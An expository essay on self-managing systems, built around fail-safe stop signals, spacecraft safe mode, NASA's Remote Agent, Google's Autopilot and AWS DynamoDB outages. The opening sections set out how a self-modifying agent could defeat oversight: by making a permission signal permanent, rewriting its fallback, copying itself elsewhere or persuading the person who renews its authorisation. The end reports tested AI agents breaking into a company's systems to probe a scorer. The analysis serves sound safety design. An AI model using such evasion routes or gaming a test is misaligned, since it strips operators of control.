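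Such a system needs renewed permission to continue, so it can stop even when nobody can send a command. But a lost signal can stop a healthy machine. Suppose the rover expects a signal every minute and each one has an independent 1% chance of getting lost. If it shuts down after one missed signal, it runs for about 100 minutes on average. If it waits for three missed signals in a row, it runs for nearly two years on average, but it also keeps driving for up to three minutes after its operators withdraw permission. In practice, losses often come together, for example when the rover drives behind a thick wall, so the real trade-off is worse.

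The response to a lost signal should therefore depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. A rover put to sleep by mistake can wake up when the signal returns, unlike a spacecraft that has destroyed itself. Stopping may also be dangerous if the rover is blocking a fire exit, so the system could first switch to the Simplex fallback, which would drive the rover home.

The signal can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing when it should stop. In NASA's method, the signal comes from an "evolvable" neural system, which can itself change, and depends on what the managing program can detect. If that program were damaged or had adapted badly, the signal could continue after the machine had become dangerous. If the program checked only that the motors and battery worked, the signal would also continue for a fully working rover on the forbidden walkway.

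A system that can edit the mechanism could make the signal permanent or remove the code that checks for it. Putting the timer in separate hardware makes such tampering harder. Abdi and colleagues use a watchdog timer, which restarts the whole computer unless a monitoring program confirms in time that the safety-critical tasks have finished. After restarting, the computer reloads all its software from memory that it can't alter while running. This would also erase any changes a self-modifying machine had made to its own programs.

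But Abdi and colleagues' watchdog detects only tasks that finish late or not at all. They assume that a fault can stop the safety controller's output but can't change its logic. If the rover rewrote its fallback to drive the wrong way, the new fallback could still finish on time. The watchdog would then not trigger a restart, even though the read-only memory would contain the correct version. Restarting on a fixed schedule would limit how long the altered version could run.

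Hardware in one computer can't stop an agent that has copied itself to another. Attaching the renewable permission to the services such agents use may work better. A bank could require a new authorisation every hour, signed with a key that the agent doesn't have. Any copy could keep running after the authorisation expired, but it couldn't make payments. This works only if the agent can't get a signature some other way, such as by persuading the person who renews it.

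## Self-managing systems in service

A radio signal takes more than half an hour to reach Jupiter, so a spacecraft there can't wait for its operators when something fails. Cloud companies run far more machines than people could adjust by hand. Space agencies and cloud companies have both relied for years on software that manages itself, and some have published the results.

### Safe mode

Spacecraft have a simple fallback called safe mode, which plays much the same role as the fallback in Simplex. A probe in safe mode suspends non-essential functions and maintains essential ones such as communication and power management, according to SwRI's *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025). NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode twice during one flyby of Jupiter in April 2025. The probe survived, but its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby, so the mission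 lost observations.

Safe-mode software can protect a spacecraft without identifying the fault. In January 2026 NASA's TESS telescope turned towards a target, but its solar panels didn't rotate to keep facing the Sun, and its batteries slowly ran down. NASA's *TESS Status Updates* (2026) reports that the telescope detected the low power, went into safe mode and returned to work three days later. The operations team worked out the cause. Popular Science's *How ‘safe mode’ protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS* explains that finding the real fault is normally the ground team's job. Safe mode therefore provides survivability but only the first part of self-healing, which is detection.

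Keeping a spacecraft safe may not be enough to save its mission. On 21 November 2026 the European-Japanese probe BepiColombo had to fire its thrusters for about 37 minutes to enter orbit around Mercury, but the burn stopped early and the probe went into safe mode. CBS News' *Spacecraft overcomes glitch to reach Mercury's orbit after 8-year journey* reports that the probe had completed about 77% of the manoeuvre, and that the European Space Agency (ESA) traced the fault to software for orientation and thruster control. The probe had power and could contact Earth, but it would have had both even if it had missed orbit and flown past Mercury.

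BepiColombo still reached orbit around Mercury, though each orbit takes 75 hours instead of 58. Clubic's *BepiColombo a écourté son freinage mais orbite autour de Mercure* attributes this to the probe's very slow approach, which let Mercury capture it despite the shortened burn. The ground team then recalculated the remaining burns. A news report reposted by HeadTopics, *BepiColombo reaches Mercury orbit after thruster burn cut short by software glitch*, adds that ESA later put the chance of the glitch at one in six. If that figure is right, the fault was not especially unlikely, and the mission survived because its planners had left a margin, not because the probe repaired anything.

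Safe mode can also fail. In February 2026 an anomaly on the Coronagraph, one of the two spacecraft in ESA's Proba-3 mission, set off a chain reaction that prevented it from entering safe mode. Dinner's *Will Proba-3 phone home?* describes how the spacecraft's solar panels turned away from the Sun and its batteries quickly drained. Operators had no contact with it for a month. ESA's *We're back* recounts that once contact resumed, they checked its systems one by one and patched the software that had started the problem.

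The American company Starfish Space permanently lost contact with its Otter spacecraft in November 2026. Boyle (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*, attributes the loss to a glitch in the fault protection system, which is meant to keep such problems from ending a mission. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* warns that engineers often add fault management only after designing the rest of a spacecraft. It is unclear whether that happened with Otter or Proba-3.

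### Remote Agent

In a more ambitious test in May 1999, NASA handed control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, to Remote Agent, a program that could diagnose a fault and plan a way to carry on. A planner turned the mission's goals into a flexible sequence of tasks, an executive carried them out, and a diagnostic component called Livingstone used the spacecraft's readings to identify which part had failed.

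Engineers simulated four failures, and Remote Agent dealt with all of them. When a camera appeared to be stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera was using. It reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped working, traced a fault to a sensor rather than the device it measured, and switched to other thrusters when one seemed stuck off. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), from the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, also describes an unplanned failure. Less than 24 hours into the experiment, Remote Agent had switched the ion engine on but failed to switch it off.

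*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, traces the executive's freeze to two parts of the program that ran at the same time. Under rare timing, each could end up waiting for an event that only the other could provide.

Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive two years earlier. A monitoring routine checked whether anything had changed since its last check, and went to sleep if nothing had. If a change arrived after the check but before the routine fell asleep, the routine missed the wake-up signal and went to sleep anyway. The fix was to make the check and the sleep a single uninterruptible step, but the code that failed in flight lacked this protection.

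They had found the earlier error with a model checker, which works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. Ordinary testing had missed the later one. A Remote Agent scientist quoted by JPL said it never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. If the flight had been like those runs, the chance of failure would have been below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Different conditions in flight are a more likely explanation than extreme bad luck, and Havelund and colleagues say the testers had not anticipated those conditions.

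JPL presents the episode as a success for self-diagnosis, because Remote Agent supplied a list of possible causes of the bug. Havelund and colleagues describe a larger role for engineers, who used the executive's low-level commands to gather information, interrupted the experiment and found the error in the code that afternoon. The engineers also wrote a patch, but the mission team didn't send it because it hadn't had enough testing and the fault was unlikely to recur. On the Friday, Remote Agent flew for another six hours and completed the remaining 30% of its objectives.

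The program handled simulated faults in the spacecraft, but people had to deal with a real fault in the program itself. The designers had prepared for this by letting either ground controllers or the probe's separate fault protection issue a command to switch off the whole experiment. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, calls the project a technological success but "a political disaster". He says that in the 13 years since, no other interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control.

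### Google's Autopilot

In data centres, self-management became routine. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sets memory and processor limits for programs at Google. At the time, the programs it managed accounted for more than 48% of the resources used across the company's machines.

A program that exceeds its memory limit may be killed, so engineers who set limits by hand usually ask for too much. The unused share is called slack:

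$$\text{slack} = \frac{\text{limit} - \text{usage}}{\text{limit}}$$

A program that uses 6 GB under a 10 GB limit has a slack of 40%.

One version of Autopilot bases a job's memory limit on either the recent peak in memory use or a high percentile of past use, depending on how much harm killing the job would do. In the percentile calculation, each reading loses half its weight every 48 hours. The software then adds a safety margin of 10–15%. A machine-learning version compares many such rules on each job's history and uses the one that would have given the lowest weighted total of shortages, waste and changes of limit. People choose the weights. Like Ashby's homeostat, this version tries many settings, but mostly on stored records, where a bad setting harms nobody.

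Rzadca and colleagues compared 5,000 jobs of each kind over a month. A job is one service, usually made up of many copies of a program, called tasks. The system kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but kills one that exceeds a soft limit only if the machine runs short of memory. A "bad day" in the table is one on which the system killed at least five of a job's tasks or a seventh of them, whichever is more.

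| How limits were set | Average slack | Days without a kill | Kills per task per day | Bad days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 98.7% | 0.069 | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, moving window | 31% | Over 99.5% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | Over 99.5% | 0.013 | 98 |

Jobs managed by Autopilot wasted less memory and failed less often. The machine-learning version had more kills per task than the simpler one, but fewer days on which a job had any kills. This was by design, since a job with hundreds of interchangeable tasks can lose one without much effect.

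Autopilot may not have caused the whole difference, because jobs weren't assigned to it at random. Owners of large jobs decided whether to use it, and they may have kept jobs with erratic memory needs under manual control. Rzadca and colleagues therefore followed 500 jobs that switched to it in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% in the month before the switch to 20% in the month after. Wasted memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and the number of days on which a job had at least one kill fell from 348 to 48.

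This is a better comparison, but it leaves out jobs whose migration failed and has no matching group that stayed under manual control. Almost all the jobs also moved from hard to soft limits when they switched, which alone could have prevented some kills. That change probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since manually managed jobs with soft limits also had many bad days. Google ran randomised trials only on small groups, because the owners of large production jobs had to consent.

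Autopilot regulates memory but doesn't repair programs. Rzadca and colleagues show a manually managed job with a memory leak, a bug that makes a program use more and more memory. The job began to fail at about 17:30, and an engineer raised its memory limit two hours later. Autopilot would probably have raised the limit in time and kept the job running while staff looked for the leak. But it would also have kept giving memory to a faulty program, perhaps leaving staff under less pressure to fix it.

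Later studies cover related tools but don't directly update these results. Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Take it to the Limit*, report that another Google method, which predicts each machine's peak load and packs work more tightly, raised usable processor capacity by 10–16%. *VERA* (2026) describes the equivalent memory tool in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in data centres. The tool takes the 90th percentile of eight days of use and adds 15%. *VERA* points out that in scientific computing, where many processes work closely together, one memory kill can end the whole job. Autopilot's tolerance of occasional kills would be a poor policy there.

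### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, software built to keep the DynamoDB database reachable instead cut off access to it. Many other services of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, depend on DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the sequence of events in unusual detail.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS updates the entries automatically as capacity changes. A component called the Planner writes plans that list the machines to use, and three independent Enactors install them. Before the outage, one Enactor was running unusually slowly:

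1. The slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and began to install it.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor installed one of them everywhere.
3. The fast Enactor started to delete plans that were much older than its own.
4. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, installed its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main regional address.
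5. The clean-up then deleted this old plan, although it was now in use, and the address record became empty.

Remote Agent's monitoring routine had a similar flaw, since in both cases the situation could change between the check and the action that relied on it. Havelund and colleagues' remedy would apply here too, so the Enactor should check and install in a single step.

The automation couldn't restore the record because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from installing another plan. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the failure of one, but all three depended on the same state. Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 am Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began.

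The disruption continued until 2:20 pm. DynamoDB had recovered, but other automated systems now had trouble with the backlog or with each other.

| System | Normal job | What went wrong | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server manager | Keeps a lease, a regularly renewed registration, for each physical server | Leases had lapsed, and there were so many to renew that attempts timed out and joined the queue again | Limited incoming work and restarted managers, from 4:14 am |
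| Network manager | Gives new virtual servers their network settings | A backlog delayed the settings | Reduced its load; delays were back to normal by 10:36 am |
| Load balancers' health checks | Take machines out of service if they fail a check | New servers failed checks because their network settings had not arrived | Switched off automatic failover at 9:36 am |

The health checks show how a repair mechanism can make things worse. Some servers failed one check and passed the next, so the system kept removing them and bringing them back. This extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered failovers that took more capacity out of service. The connection errors stopped once engineers disabled the repair mechanism and all the healthy servers could return.

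The support site failed in a subtler way. It moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass an account-data service that didn't respond. But the service returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The site's design covered a missing response but not an incorrect one, and Brinkschulte's scheme for processor cores had the same gap.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition between them and add protection against bad plans. It also promised to cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which would limit the damage from a wrong decision. The company planned to limit new network work based on queue length and to test the recovery of server leases, because it had no established procedure for that recovery during the outage.

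### The DynamoDB outage of 2015

DynamoDB had also failed in September 2015, when a brief network fault triggered the disruption. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* explains that DynamoDB's storage servers regularly query a central metadata service to find out which parts of which tables they should hold. A server that gets no response in time stops serving customers and tries again. This precaution makes sense for a single server, which might otherwise work from an outdated list.

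Over the preceding months, a popular new feature had made these lists much longer, and some took nearly the maximum allowed time to prepare. AWS wasn't monitoring their size closely enough to notice. When the network fault made many servers request their lists at once, the responses took too long, so the servers withdrew from service and retried. The retries slowed the metadata service further, and servers that the network fault hadn't affected began to fail their routine checks. Within 18 minutes, about 55% of customers' requests were failing.

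Engineers tried to add capacity to the metadata service, but it was too busy to process their commands. At 5:06 am, nearly three hours after the fault, they paused the servers' requests. The service could then accept the commands, and DynamoDB was working for most customers by 7:10 am.

Both outages also impaired the means of fixing them. In 2025, AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before the recovery could proceed. An emergency control that depends on the failing system may stop working when somebody needs it, so a stop command should have its own route to the machine.

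### Failures that outlast their cause

A metastable failure is a bad state that persists after its trigger has gone. The storage servers in 2015 and the server manager in 2025 both got into one. Retries can keep such a state going, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a service can complete 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If a request fails, the sender retries it up to three times. A failed attempt uses half as much capacity as a successful one, because the service has done part of the work by the time the sender gives up. If $L$ attempts arrive each second and $C$ of them succeed, then under overload

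$$C + \tfrac{1}{2}(L - C) = 1000, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = 2000 - L$$

At 1,200 attempts a second, the service completes 800, about enough to keep up with new requests. At 2,000 or more, it completes none.

Now suppose the network fails for long enough that every request uses all its retries. There are then 800 new requests and 2,400 retries each second, or 3,200 attempts. When the network recovers, the service receives all 3,200 and completes none, which causes another 2,400 retries. The service stays down even though the network is working and customers are sending no more new requests than before.

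Adding capacity would help, but the failing attempts use as much capacity as 1,600 successful ones, so the service would need room for more than 1,600 requests a second before it could complete any. Before the fault, room for 1,000 was ample. Turning requests away early takes fewer resources. If a gate lets in only 900 attempts a second and rejects the rest using almost no capacity, all 900 succeed. That is more than the 800 new requests arriving each second, so the retries die out. AWS's pause in 2015 worked in a similar way, and in 2025 its engineers limited incoming work and restarted the server managers to empty the queues.

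Limiting retries can prevent the problem. With at most one retry per request, the load after the fault would be 1,600 attempts a second. The service would complete 400 of these, fewer retries would follow, and the load would fall back to 800 without intervention. With two retries, the load would reach 2,400 and the service would stay down. Capping retries at 10% of new requests would keep the load to at most 880, within normal capacity.

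After the 2015 outage, AWS increased the metadata service's capacity, reduced how often storage servers queried it and lengthened the time they waited for a response. It also planned to divide the service into many copies, each responsible for only some of the storage servers, so that an overload in one copy would not spread to all the others.

These remedies require somebody to consider how the servers behave together, though the system itself doesn't have to diagnose the failure. Each storage server followed a reasonable rule for protecting itself, but their combined actions kept the database down.

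### What outage reports leave out

Companies write long reports when automation fails badly, but rarely when it works. AWS mentions that DynamoDB normally handled brief network faults without any effect on performance, but it doesn't say how many of these faults occurred. Readers can therefore learn from the reports how a failure happened, but not how often self-repair fails or whether people would have done better. In 2025 DynamoDB alone had hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and updating them manually would have produced errors too.

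Spacecraft records are a little more balanced, since mission teams also announce recoveries. According to a JPL release, Juno had unexpectedly entered safe mode four times since reaching Jupiter in 2016, and it recovered fully each time. But four recoveries out of four are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true recovery rate as low as about 47%. Autopilot provides the best figures of this kind, because it was monitored on ordinary days as well as bad ones.

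Even a complete count would provide little evidence about self-modification. Autopilot changes limits, the Enactors changed address records, and Remote Agent changed its plans, but none of them could rewrite the human-written rules they followed or alter the controls that people used to stop them. For example, engineers could switch off AWS's DNS automation worldwide and rely on it to stay off.

Not every incident with an autonomous agent is evidence about self-modification. To show that self-modification caused harm in service, investigators would need to find a change that the system made to itself and show that the earlier version would have behaved differently. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR, which investigated, concluded that the agents seemed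 to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. That explanation doesn't involve any change to their own code or weights.
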